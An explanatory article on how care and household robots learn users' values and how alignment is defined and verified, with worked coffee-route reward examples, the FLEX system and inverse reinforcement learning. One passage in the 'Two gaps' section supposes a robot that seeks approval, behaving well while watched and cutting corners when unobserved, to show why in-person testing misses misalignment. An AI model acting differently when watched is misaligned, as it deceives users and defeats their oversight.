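# How adaptive robots learn what their users value, and how to verify that they are aligned

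## What it means for a robot to learn a person's values

A personal robot helps someone at home by fetching things, giving reminders or guiding a routine. A care robot does the same for a person who is old, ill or disabled. Two people in one household may want quite different things from the same robot, so researchers have developed methods for a robot to infer what its user cares about from what that person demonstrates, corrects, says or habitually does. This work is part of value alignment, the wider study of how to make artificial systems do what people want or what is good for them, and how to check that they do.

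Brian and Brenda Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, live with a care robot. Brian, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. Their robot, which they call Robbie, is a wheeled Stretch 4 that Hello Robot makes and sells for nearly $30,000 (O'Brien, 2026, *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, Associated Press). A University of New Hampshire (UNH) laboratory runs the robot's trial. Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room and prompts Brian to exercise, eat lunch or drink water.

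Robbie uses its own cameras and sensors, and others around the apartment, to work out where it is and who is in the room. It gives the washing prompts only after Brian has gone into the bathroom, and plays the exercise video after he says "yes". But its daily activities come from a programmed care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall. O'Brien's account doesn't describe Robbie learning whether Brian would rather exercise before lunch, or whether he minds one sort of reminder more than another. A robot can be very useful without learning anything about its user's values. Brian told O'Brien that Robbie "just really kind of set me free almost", and Brenda can now leave him with it while she buys groceries.

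### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

People who build and sell these machines tend to call all of this personalisation. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) use the word more strictly in *Responsible Personalisation*. They ask who starts a change in the robot's behaviour, how the change happens, and what the robot retains afterwards.

Under customisation, the user specifies the change. *An Adaptive Software Framework for Dementia-care Robots* (Gu, Begum and colleagues, 2020) describes an example, an earlier robot from the same UNH laboratory. The robot had a file listing its available actions and their effects, and a planner, a program that strings actions together to reach a goal. Family caregivers cannot reasonably edit such a file, so they filled in a questionnaire, mostly yes/no and multiple choice, and software rewrote the file from their answers. The default medication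 protocol had the robot find the person, play a reminder and telephone the caregiver if the person did not respond. Caregivers commonly wanted the robot to find the pill bottle as well. The software picked out "find" and "bottle" from that request, and the planner added the step.

Eight caregivers took part after watching graduate students act out the default protocols. The study is therefore evidence that lay people can change the plan, but not that the changed plan works at home. The caregivers filled in the form, so the robot was set up with their preferences, even though the person with dementia would get the reminders.

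Adaptation means that the robot responds to its surroundings, whether or not it keeps a record of the individual. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs) describes such a rule from the UNH home study. If the person stands at the microwave for a set number of seconds, the system treats this as a sign of confusion, and the robot drives over and plays an instructional video on its screen. The video is customised, because somebody made it for that household, but the rule that triggers it doesn't require the robot to remember anything from previous days.

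A robot personalises its behaviour by inferring things about one person, storing them in a *user model*, and revising the model as evidence comes in. Andriella and colleagues give the example of an assistive robot that shifts its reminders to fit an older adult's daily routine.

By this standard, most of the tailoring in the UNH project has come from the researchers. Momotaz Begum, who leads its technical side, says in HealthTech's *The Path Forward to Advancing Care for Dementia Patients* (2026) that "without meaningful personalization, individual care goals simply cannot be met". She told Sanborn, in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (2025), that the researchers learn what support each family wants and then adapt the software to provide it. One household got a reminder to go for a walk when the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Another needed an alert because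 the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. There may be some personalisation in the strict sense too, since a colleague of Begum's told Sanborn that in some cases the AI recognises patterns and starts support by itself. Andriella and colleagues expect such mixtures and present their terms as regions on a continuum.

The distinction matters because it shows where mistakes come from. A caregiver who ticks the wrong box can untick it, but a robot that draws the wrong conclusion from three weeks of somebody's behaviour may act on it for months before anyone notices. Andriella and colleagues also warn that a robot with little data may fall back on stereotypes.

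### Preferences, values and interests

A user model needs to be more specific than "what the user wants," as an episode from the UNH pilots shows. According to Sanborn, one participant at first liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear the right shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive. Jing Wang, who studies the project's ethical side, explained that the reminder had started to affect the participant's sense of independence. He felt he already knew how to do this.

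His *preference*, meaning his ranking of one option above another, had reversed. His *values*, the lasting concerns that give him reasons for many preferences, may not have changed. Independence could have mattered to him just as much at the start, before the reminder began to feel like a comment on his abilities. His *interests* are what is in fact good for him, including not falling on the walk and presumably also feeling capable. Whether dropping the reminder served his interests depends on whether he puts on the right shoes unprompted, which his preference and values don't determine.

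A robot that stored only the preference might generalise too far from the refusal and drop the medication reminders as well, or generalise too little and start prompting him about his coat. A robot that also had some representation of independence could do better by not prompting him about things he manages himself and keeping the prompts for things he forgets.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a similar distinction between preferences, which rest on a person's current understanding of the options, and values, which are criteria for choosing that people treat as ends in themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about values and can serve as proxies for them, but make a poor final target.

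In practice, a robot relies mostly on *revealed preferences*, which it infers from a person's choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that these may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference has narrowed to fit a person's circumstances, as when a housebound person stops wanting to go out. *Position* (2024) raises the same worries and concludes that researchers would have to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences they observe.

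As evidence, compliance has similar weaknesses. According to UNH (2026), the current robot also ensures that people comply with its prompts. Compliance is easy to count, but a person may comply just to make the prompting stop.

A robot should not necessarily overrule people for their own good. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the stakeholders agreed that a resident who refuses a therapy session after the robot's reminder gets the last word. They recognized that this conflicted with the value of care, but ranked autonomy higher. However, one of them put safety first when discussing a case in which staff could not find the resident afterwards. So to learn someone's values, a robot has to learn how they rank against each other in particular situations, not just which values the person holds.

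### States, rewards and regret

To compute with a user's values, researchers write them as a rule for scoring outcomes. For example, a robot might have three routes for bringing its user a cup of coffee. Route A takes 1 minute and passes close to an open laptop. Route B takes 3 minutes and Route C takes 10, and both stay clear of the laptop.

This example is a simpler version of a similar task in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), where a robot arm carries a fragile ceramic cup, which may slip, above a table with a laptop on it and a person right beside it. That task has eight candidate features, including the distance to the laptop, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup.

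A *state* is a situation the robot can be in, including where it is, where the laptop is and which routes are open. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as setting off along route A. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of the situation. The toy problem's two features are the minutes that pass and whether the cup goes by the laptop. A *reward function* scores outcomes, often by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state. *Regret* is how much worse the robot's policy scores than the best possible policy, under the user's true reward function.

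The symbols below follow Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*. Write $\phi(s)$ for the list of feature values in state $s$, and $\mathbf{w}$ for the matching list of weights. The reward is

$$R(s) = \mathbf{w}^T \phi(s),$$

which just means: multiply each feature by its weight and add. This is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the situation. The expected score of a policy $\pi$, starting from state $s$, is

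$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over whatever chance brings when the robot follows $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest score that any policy can reach from $s$, then the regret of $\pi$ in that state is $V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$. (Technical papers call $V$ the "value" of a state or policy, and often speak of a person's "values" when they mean the reward function. Neither use says anything about privacy or independence.)

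The example leaves out discounting because it makes little difference to a trip across the house. The user's weights are −1 for each minute and −5 for passing the laptop, so this user would wait up to five extra minutes to keep coffee away from the laptop.

| Route | Minutes | Passes the laptop | Score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | −1 − 5 = −6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | no | −3 | 0 |
| C | 10 | no | −10 | 7 |

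Route B is best. Less obviously, C, the slow route that never endangers anything, serves this user worse than A. A robot that had learned to protect the laptop but nothing about the user's time would score B and C the same, and might well pick C. In a real home, the robot has to infer the two weights from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons.

### When a robot counts as aligned

Brown and colleagues turn regret into a definition. They call a policy $\pi$ *$\epsilon$-value aligned* in a given environment exactly when its regret never exceeds $\epsilon$ there, whichever state the robot starts from:

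$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Epsilon is the tolerance. When it is zero, the robot is exactly aligned and always serves the user as well as any robot could.

In the coffee example, one point of reward is worth one minute of the user's time, so epsilon can be read in minutes. With all three routes open, a robot that takes route A passes at a tolerance of 3, but only a robot that takes route B passes at a tolerance of 2. These numbers are meaningful only once the reward scale is fixed, because doubling both weights would double every regret without changing any choice.

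The words "for every state" matter most in the definition, because a robot with the wrong weights can still choose well in some states. Suppose a robot has learned the right weight for time but puts −50 on passing the laptop, ten times too much. With all routes open, it scores A at −51, B at −3 and C at −10, so it takes B and has no regret. If a chair blocks route B, the user would rather have the coffee by A, at −6, than wait for C, at −10. The robot still scores A at −51, so it takes C, and its regret is 4. Someone who had watched it for months in an uncluttered house would have seen no sign of the error.

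By the same arithmetic, the robot can misjudge the laptop penalty and still choose correctly. Any penalty above 2 points makes B better than A, and any penalty below 9 makes A better than C once B is blocked. A robot that had settled on 3 or 8 would do exactly what this user wants in both situations, so alignment in this sense does not require the robot to recover the user's weights. More generally, Brown and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy.

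Low regret on average seems the wrong standard for a care robot, although it would be much easier to achieve. The man with the hip fracture spends very little of his week trying to get out of bed at night, so a robot that did nothing at those moments could still have an excellent average. The stricter standard is hard to check directly because nobody can observe a robot in every state of a real home. Designers of verification tests therefore look for a few questions whose answers cover many states.

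### Two gaps

The definition takes the user's reward function $R$ as given and does not specify what $R$ should represent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible goals of alignment, and the definition allows $R$ to be based on any of them.

Users' choices can differ from what is good for them. Suppose that −5 is a fair measure of how bad passing the laptop is for the user overall, but the user keeps sending the robot along route A because they haven't noticed that the cup leaks. A robot that fits its weights to those choices will conclude that the laptop penalty is below 2. It will take route A and have zero regret under the reward function it has learned. Its regret measured against the user's interests is 3, but it could not detect the difference from its own calculation.

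The values a robot displays in its speech and visible behaviour can also differ from the objective it pursues. For example, a robot might put the user's approval first and speed second. While the user is watching, it carries the coffee along route B and mentions the laptop in its spoken explanation. When the user is in another room, its choice of route can't affect their approval, so it takes route A. Its regret in those states is 3, so it fails the definition at any tolerance below 3. But a user who tests the robot in person will see only the trips along route B and find nothing wrong.

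## Choosing how to represent what a user cares about

The coffee example started with its two features already chosen. In a real home, somebody has to decide that minutes and laptops matter, and that the colour of the mug doesn't, before a robot can estimate any weights. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and attributed many failures of robot learning to a mismatch between the aspects of a task that the person judges it by and those that the robot computes.

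A robot could learn directly from its camera images and joint angles, without a more compact representation. This data probably contains whatever the person cares about, along with much that is irrelevant. Bobu and colleagues note that this approach can take thousands of demonstrations per task to work across varied conditions, which no family will provide. More compact representations differ in what they can express, what a person can check and how they fail.

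| Representation | What it can express | What a person can inspect | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on fixed features | Trade-offs between things the designer thought of | A short list of numbers | The list omits something the user cares about |
| Features that a language model writes and edits | Trade-offs between things the user mentions | Feature names, and code for those who read it | The model misjudges what a remark was about, or how widely it applies |
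| Rules in plain text | Almost anything a person can put into words | The wording | The wording doesn't settle how the robot will apply it |
| Named values from a taxonomy | Which broad concerns are at stake | Labels and definitions | The label doesn't determine an action |
| "Thick" models, which store reasons along with rankings | Why the user prefers something | The reasons | Few working systems exist |

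### Three ways a feature set can be wrong

The simplest fault is a missing feature. Suppose the robot counts minutes but has no laptop feature, and the user demonstrates route B. No value of the weight on minutes makes B the best route, because a negative weight favours A and a positive one favours C. The robot can only treat the demonstration as a mistake or infer that the user is in no hurry, and it would be wrong either way. So a missing feature also distorts the weights on the features the robot does have.

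A feature can also be irrelevant. If a fruit bowl happens to stand beside route B during every demonstration, a robot that represents the bowl as a feature may conclude that the user likes coffee to be carried past it, and nobody will notice the mistake until someone moves the bowl.

Finally, a feature can be too specific or too general. The robot may track distance to the laptop when the user wants coffee kept away from all electronics. If the laptop is the only electronic device in the room, the two features have the same value.

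Bobu and colleagues give a formula that covers all of this. In slightly simplified form, write $\phi_R(s)$ for the robot's features in situation $s$ and $\phi_H(s)$ for the ones the person uses. The alignment between them is

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \left\| F^T \phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s) \right\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\phi_R).$$

The matrix $F$ approximates the person's features as closely as possible using weighted sums of the robot's features. The first term measures the remaining error across all situations. The second adds a penalty for every feature the robot keeps, weighted by $\lambda$, which the designer picks. A missing feature increases the first term, and an irrelevant one increases the second. If the robot has a laptop feature where it should have an electronics feature, the first term also increases, but only in situations that contain a phone or some other device, so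 a small sample of situations can miss the error.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so the formula works better as a definition of the goal than as a test. In one of the few attempts to measure something like it, features that people taught the robot one at a time had about a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

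A robot may also have the right feature but compute it badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method for telling this fault from a missing feature when a robot arm can't interpret a person's pushes. The distinction matters because the robot has to ask the person for new data about a missing feature, but it can often fix a badly learned one by training on altered copies of the data it already has.

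### Editing features by talking to the robot

Demonstrations are a poor way to point out a missing feature, because a single trajectory is compatible with many explanations. A sentence can name the feature outright. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) builds on this with FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's feature set after each spoken or typed correction. If $\Phi^k$ is the current feature set and $\ell^k$ is the user's latest correction, the aim is to find the feature set that best explains the correction:

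$$\Phi^{k+1} = \arg\max_{\Phi} P(\Phi \mid \Phi^k, \ell^k).$$

FLEX doesn't compute this probability. It uses the language model's answers as an approximation, and breaks the job into three operations.

For example, a robot might be tracking its distance to a bowl when a user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" In the first operation, ADD, the language model checks whether the existing features cover this remark. They don't, so the model proposes a new feature, distance to the laptop, and a second query produces a short Python function that computes it.

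In the next step, GENERALIZE, the language model states the intent behind the remark in a sentence or two and checks each feature against it. It may broaden a feature only by using properties that the scene description lists. The laptop's properties include "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's include "metal" and "electronic", so the model has to recognise that a spill would ruin them because they are electronic. It then rewrites the function to cover every electronic object.

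MASK removes features the robot no longer needs. The language model evaluates each feature separately, because this proved more consistent than asking for the whole list at once, and it removes the bowl from the list. MASK runs last so that it evaluates the features in their final form. The robot then re-estimates its weights from demonstrations, using methods the next section explains.

In FLEX, language determines which features count, and demonstrations determine how much weight each one gets. But people don't separate the two when they speak. "Stay even further away from the laptop" is mostly about the weight, and FLEX ignores that information.

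FLEX also has no operation for narrowing a feature that is too broad. That could matter, because the right breadth is hard to predict. In the researchers' opening example, the laptop remark leads straight to a feature for all electronics, but in a later example, almost the same remark adds only the laptop. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a related system that infers a user's intent from demonstrations. It lists the same problem as a limitation of its method, noting that language models may vary unpredictably in how abstractly they state an intent.

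### How well FLEX works

The main measure is *normalized reward*, which places the robot's score on a scale from the worst possible trajectory to the best:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

In the coffee example, route B scores 1, route C scores 0 and route A scores (−6 + 10)/(−3 + 10), or about 0.57. One minus the normalized reward equals the regret divided by the gap between the best and worst rewards, so the score depends on how bad the worst option is. Adding a 60-minute route through the garden would raise route A's normalized reward to about 0.95, although the user would be no better off.

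In the first experiment, a simulated robot crossed a 9-by-9 grid. In the kitchen version, it had to avoid a stove and a kettle, while a fridge made no difference. The researchers built seven scenarios, one for each combination of edits a correction might require, and compared FLEX with three baselines. ALGAE only adds features. Mask-From-Exhaustive starts with a long list of features and only removes them. The third baseline queries the language model once for a whole new feature set.

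| Edits needed | FLEX | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | Single query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

An irrelevant feature did little harm by itself, much less than a feature at the wrong level. ALGAE scored 0.95 even though it couldn't remove the fridge feature, presumably because the demonstrations let the robot give that feature a weight near zero.

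The researchers conclude that all three operations are necessary. That follows partly from the design, since they built the scenarios from those operations. They also didn't test FLEX with one operation switched off. The finding that a single query does worse is more informative, because that baseline could make any edit.

They also ran each operation by itself 105 times. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. All the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a newer one may do better.

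A second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, used five corrections in sequence. In the coffee version, the user first sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. Then a laptop appears, and the user tells the robot to avoid it. When the bowl appears next to the laptop, the two features conflict until the user tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lies beside the laptop. The robot avoids both and the user is satisfied, although the robot has no feature for the phone. The missing feature becomes apparent in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone. Averaged over this task and two similar ones, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the baselines got worse with more corrections.

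For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 12 people from a university pool, five of whom had little or no experience of robots. Each participant gave five typed corrections to each of FLEX, ALGAE and the mask-only baseline. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and not disturbing things that were already right. The difference between FLEX and the mask-only baseline was significant only for understanding intent. The participants watched a simulation because some of the baselines moved the arm erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

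The researchers assigned each task a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants a goal trajectory to correct towards, so participants did not express preferences of their own. This made the conditions comparable, and the study does show that FLEX can handle the way ordinary people phrase things. But nearly everybody shares the assigned preferences, and a language model could have guessed them. The researchers say that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone with a weak left arm might want the cup right next to the laptop because that is the only spot they can reach. The study doesn't test preferences like this, although a personal robot is most useful when it can learn them.

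### Rules in plain text

A robot can keep a user's remarks as sentences, rather than turning them into features, and give them to a language model before each decision. In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme plan to start with textual descriptions of values. Text can express things that are awkward to measure, such as "don't talk about my illness when my grandchildren are here". It's also the only representation in the table that most users could edit without help.

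A user can read every rule and still not know what the robot will do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. If the system has been instructed to be helpful, it could follow that instruction by handing over the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without giving the answers. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may make the system refuse to give any medical advice. The paper's examples come mostly from chatbots, but a care robot with the rules "keep her safe" and "respect her independence" would face the same difficulty whenever its user declined a reminder.

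Abbo and Belpaeme also worry that language models don't follow a reasoning process anyone can verify, and that their training data reflect the values of only part of the population. They are considering a formal model as an alternative.

### Named values from a taxonomy

A designer can start from an existing list of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory describes people in general using ten basic values, including security, benevolence and self-direction. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) extended the list to 19. In *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures* (2019), Li, Milani and colleagues asked people in China and the United States what a household robot should do in various scenarios, to learn how they rank ten norms for such a robot, including safety, privacy, efficiency, honesty and following the owner's commands.

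The Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Value Compass is a third list. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, started from 43 papers about robots in healthcare, education and homes, then revised their findings with experts in ethics and philosophy. The resulting list groups 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Agency here means physical freedom to act, and autonomy means freedom of thought. Both the papers and the experts were mainly Western.

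The Compass is a web tool for researchers designing a robot, not a model that runs inside one. Twenty researchers tried it. They mostly agreed that it helped them find values they would otherwise have missed (4.05 out of 5), but were lukewarm about using it in their own studies (2.90).

The list of values a robot uses affects what it can record. The man in the University of New Hampshire pilot who came to resent the reminder about his shoes was concerned about his independence. A robot could record this as self-direction using Schwartz's list, or as agency, autonomy or perhaps dignity using the Compass. None of the household norms fits well. A robot using them might record the complaint under "consider human feelings" and make the reminder gentler without addressing his independence.

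Han, Kim and Jo (2026) provide a larger comparison in *RobotValues*. For their benchmark, which a later section covers, they had a language model label 59,612 possible robot actions under both Schwartz's values and the household norms. "Security" covered 37% of the actions in Schwartz's sense, which includes safety and social stability, but 1.4% as a household norm, where it means safeguarding sensitive information. Privacy accounted for 8% of the actions under the household norms but is not one of Schwartz's ten values. Power, hedonism and stimulation together accounted for only 105 actions. The comparison somewhat favours the household norms, because Han and colleagues used those norms and the Compass to generate the actions.

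A robot needs more than a good label for each value. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) points out that descriptions of values are too abstract to build from, so a designer has to translate them into social norms and then into formal requirements. Its example is a care robot that should respect its user's freedom of choice and also follow the doctor's care plan. A list containing "autonomy" and "health" wouldn't determine what the robot should do when the user refuses a walk.

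### Models that store reasons

Suppose two users both put a weight of −5 on passing the laptop, one because the robot might spill a drink on it and the other because the robot's camera might see the screen. When the robot comes back with an empty cup, the first user no longer minds which way it goes, but the second minds as much as before. Their weights are identical, so the robot can't use them to predict this difference.

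Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value* to hold this kind of information. A thick model records the reasons that justify a person's ranking of options, whereas a preference is only the ranking. For instance, someone may value honesty because it enables trust, or look after their health so they can be there for their children. A thick model also restricts what can count as a value, to exclude passing fads, addictions and slogans. In one project they describe, a language model interviews people about difficult choices and stores what each person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out anything that is only a means to something else.

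This should help a robot in new situations, because a user's reasons still apply there even when a ranking may not. But somebody has to decide what counts as a proper value, and a model that discards all instrumental goals would lose many that a household robot needs to know about, such as keeping the hallway clear. Long reflective interviews would also be hard for many people with dementia. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

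### The case for and against a single reward

Weighted features, including the ones FLEX edits, are all combined into one number. A reasonable argument for this rests on a classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms of rationality. Some researchers go further and hold that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising reward. A robot also has to do something in every situation, and a single number always gives it a way to choose.

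*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* collects the objections. One is that a reward scoring each moment separately can't express a preference about how moments connect, such as wanting the robot to keep a promise. The standard reply is to include the history in the state, so that "the robot promised to wake the user at four" becomes a fact about the present. That works, but the designer has to foresee which parts of the past will matter. Some formalisms, such as temporal logics, express these preferences directly.

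A deeper objection is that some values may have no common scale. For example, a woman may be unable to say whether she would rather have the robot follow her upstairs every night, which is safer, or leave her alone, which feels more like her own home. If she valued the two options equally, a small bonus, such as having the robot carry her tea up as well, would decide it. But she may still be unable to say. Giving each option a number can't represent this, because two equal numbers stop being equal as soon as one of them increases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people do have such gaps in their preferences.

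A defender of a single score can argue that the robot must either follow her or not, and either choice implies some exchange rate between safety and independence, so the designer might as well write it down. I agree that the action implies a rate, but I think the robot should first check whether the choice is a hard one. A robot that keeps the two scores separate can detect a hard choice and ask her, whereas a robot with one score will just pick the action that scores higher. Separate scores don't determine an action, though, so someone still has to add a rule, such as minimising intrusion within a fixed limit on risk. A robot that asks about every hard choice would also soon be a nuisance.

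The last objection is that a total doesn't preserve the reasons behind it, as the example of the two laptop users showed. The defender can fix that example by adding one feature for spillable liquid near electronics and another for screens in the camera's view. Adding features is less convincing for a concept like helpfulness, which depends on working out what the other person is trying to do. In either case, the robot would need to know the user's reasons to know which features to add.

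*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that any replacement would have to be compact too. It concludes that learning a reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Carrying coffee past a laptop is such a task, but deciding whether to repeat a reminder that someone has refused may not be. Giving up a single reward function would also make verification harder, because $\epsilon$-value alignment is defined in terms of regret, which assumes one reward function.

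## Learning from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A robot that has the right features still needs a weight for each one, which users can rarely supply. Few people know how many extra minutes they would wait to keep coffee away from their laptop. A robot can instead infer the weights from what users do. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the basic problem, which is to observe someone's behaviour, assume it is the best behaviour under some reward function, and find that function. This is the inverse of reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward and the machine searches for good behaviour.

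Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the user in the coffee example always takes route B, never the quicker A, which passes the laptop, or the slower C. If each minute takes off 1 point, any laptop penalty above 2 makes B the best route. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because all the routes then tie. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed behaviour most widely from the alternatives. In this example, B's lead over the runner-up is widest, at 7 points, for any penalty of 9 or more. But this user's true penalty is 5, so a robot that uses a penalty of 10 will wrongly take C over A whenever B is blocked. That choice comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties between rewards, not from anything the user did.

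### Allowing for mistakes

Real people don't always choose the best option. If a user takes route A once, perhaps while half asleep, a robot that assumes perfect choices must rule out every penalty above 2. The *noisily rational* model assumes only that people choose better options more often. The probability that a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ picks option $i$ is

$$P(i \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(j)}},$$

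where $R(i)$ is the option's score under those weights and the sum runs over all the available options. The parameter $\beta$ represents how reliably the person chooses. At zero, they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the best option nearly every time.

Suppose the robot knows that a minute costs 1 point but has two equally likely hypotheses about the laptop, a penalty of 5 or of 0. The user has a choice between A and B, and takes B. If the penalty is 5, A scores −6 and B scores −3, so with $\beta = 1$ the user would take B with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.95. If the penalty is 0, A scores −1 and B still scores −3, and the probability of B is only 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it predicted the choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

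$$P(\text{penalty } 5 \mid B) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89.$$

The same choice means much less if the robot assumes a less reliable user.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Chance of B if the penalty is 5 | Chance of B if the penalty is 0 | Probability of 5 after seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 | 1.00 |

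### What a wrong beta does

Setting $\beta$ too low mostly wastes the user's time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the robot has to see nine trips by route B to become as confident as it would after one trip with $\beta = 1$.

Setting $\beta$ too high is worse. Suppose a user does mind about the laptop, with a penalty of 5, but is often distracted, so their true $\beta$ is 0.1. Over 100 cups, they take B about 57 times and A about 43 times. A robot with the right $\beta$ would be about 95% sure that the penalty is 5. A robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ would be more than 99.9% sure that the penalty is zero, because it treats each trip by A as stronger evidence than each trip by B. If the user had taken B 60 times and A 40 times, the same robot would have been more than 99.9% sure that the penalty is 5.

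Letting the robot consider every possible penalty instead of just two doesn't help much. With $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 2.3 predicts that the user will take B 57% of the time, which is exactly how often the user does take it. However many choices between A and B the robot sees, it can't distinguish a distracted user who cares a lot from a reliable user who hardly cares. It needs to see a different choice, such as B against C, where only the minutes differ. The reliable user would then take B 99.9% of the time, and the distracted one about 67%.

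*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) varied this parameter in a simulated navigation task. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. With a very low setting, it learned nothing from the demonstrations. With a very high one, many different rewards predicted the same single path, so the demonstrator could not show the robot which reward was right. All of this assumes that lapses are random, which a later section questions.

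### Learning from whole paths

A demonstration is usually a long series of movements, so the robot needs a probability for each possible path. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered the distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, and chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. The noisily rational formula, applied to whole paths, gives this distribution.

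Suppose the user carries 20 cups, 17 of them by B, two by A and one by C. The average trip takes 3.15 minutes, and one trip in ten passes the laptop. The algorithm guesses some weights, computes the averages those weights predict, and adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap:

$$\nabla L(\mathbf{w}) = \bar{\phi}_{\text{demonstrated}} - \bar{\phi}_{\text{predicted}}.$$

Here $L$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. The gap is zero when the weights are about −0.40 per minute and −2.95 for passing the laptop, so passing the laptop counts as much as 7.3 minutes. The overall size of the weights includes $\beta$, so weights of −1 and −7.3 with $\beta = 0.40$ would predict the same behaviour. The estimate of 7.3 minutes is also fragile, since it would have been 9.0 if the user had taken C twice and B only 16 times.

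A robot may not need accurate weights to do well, though. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's own reward function, even if the algorithm never recovers that function. This works because the reward is a weighted sum of features, so two policies with the same average feature totals get the same average total reward, whatever the weights are.

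The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with an explicit prior over reward functions and keeps a distribution over them instead of a single estimate. It also applies the noisily rational formula to each action in turn, which Ziebart and colleagues objected to. If three routes are equally good but two of them begin with the same turning, a model of single actions gives the lone route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. It gives a route a lower probability just because it shares its first turning with another. Their model gives each route a probability of one third.

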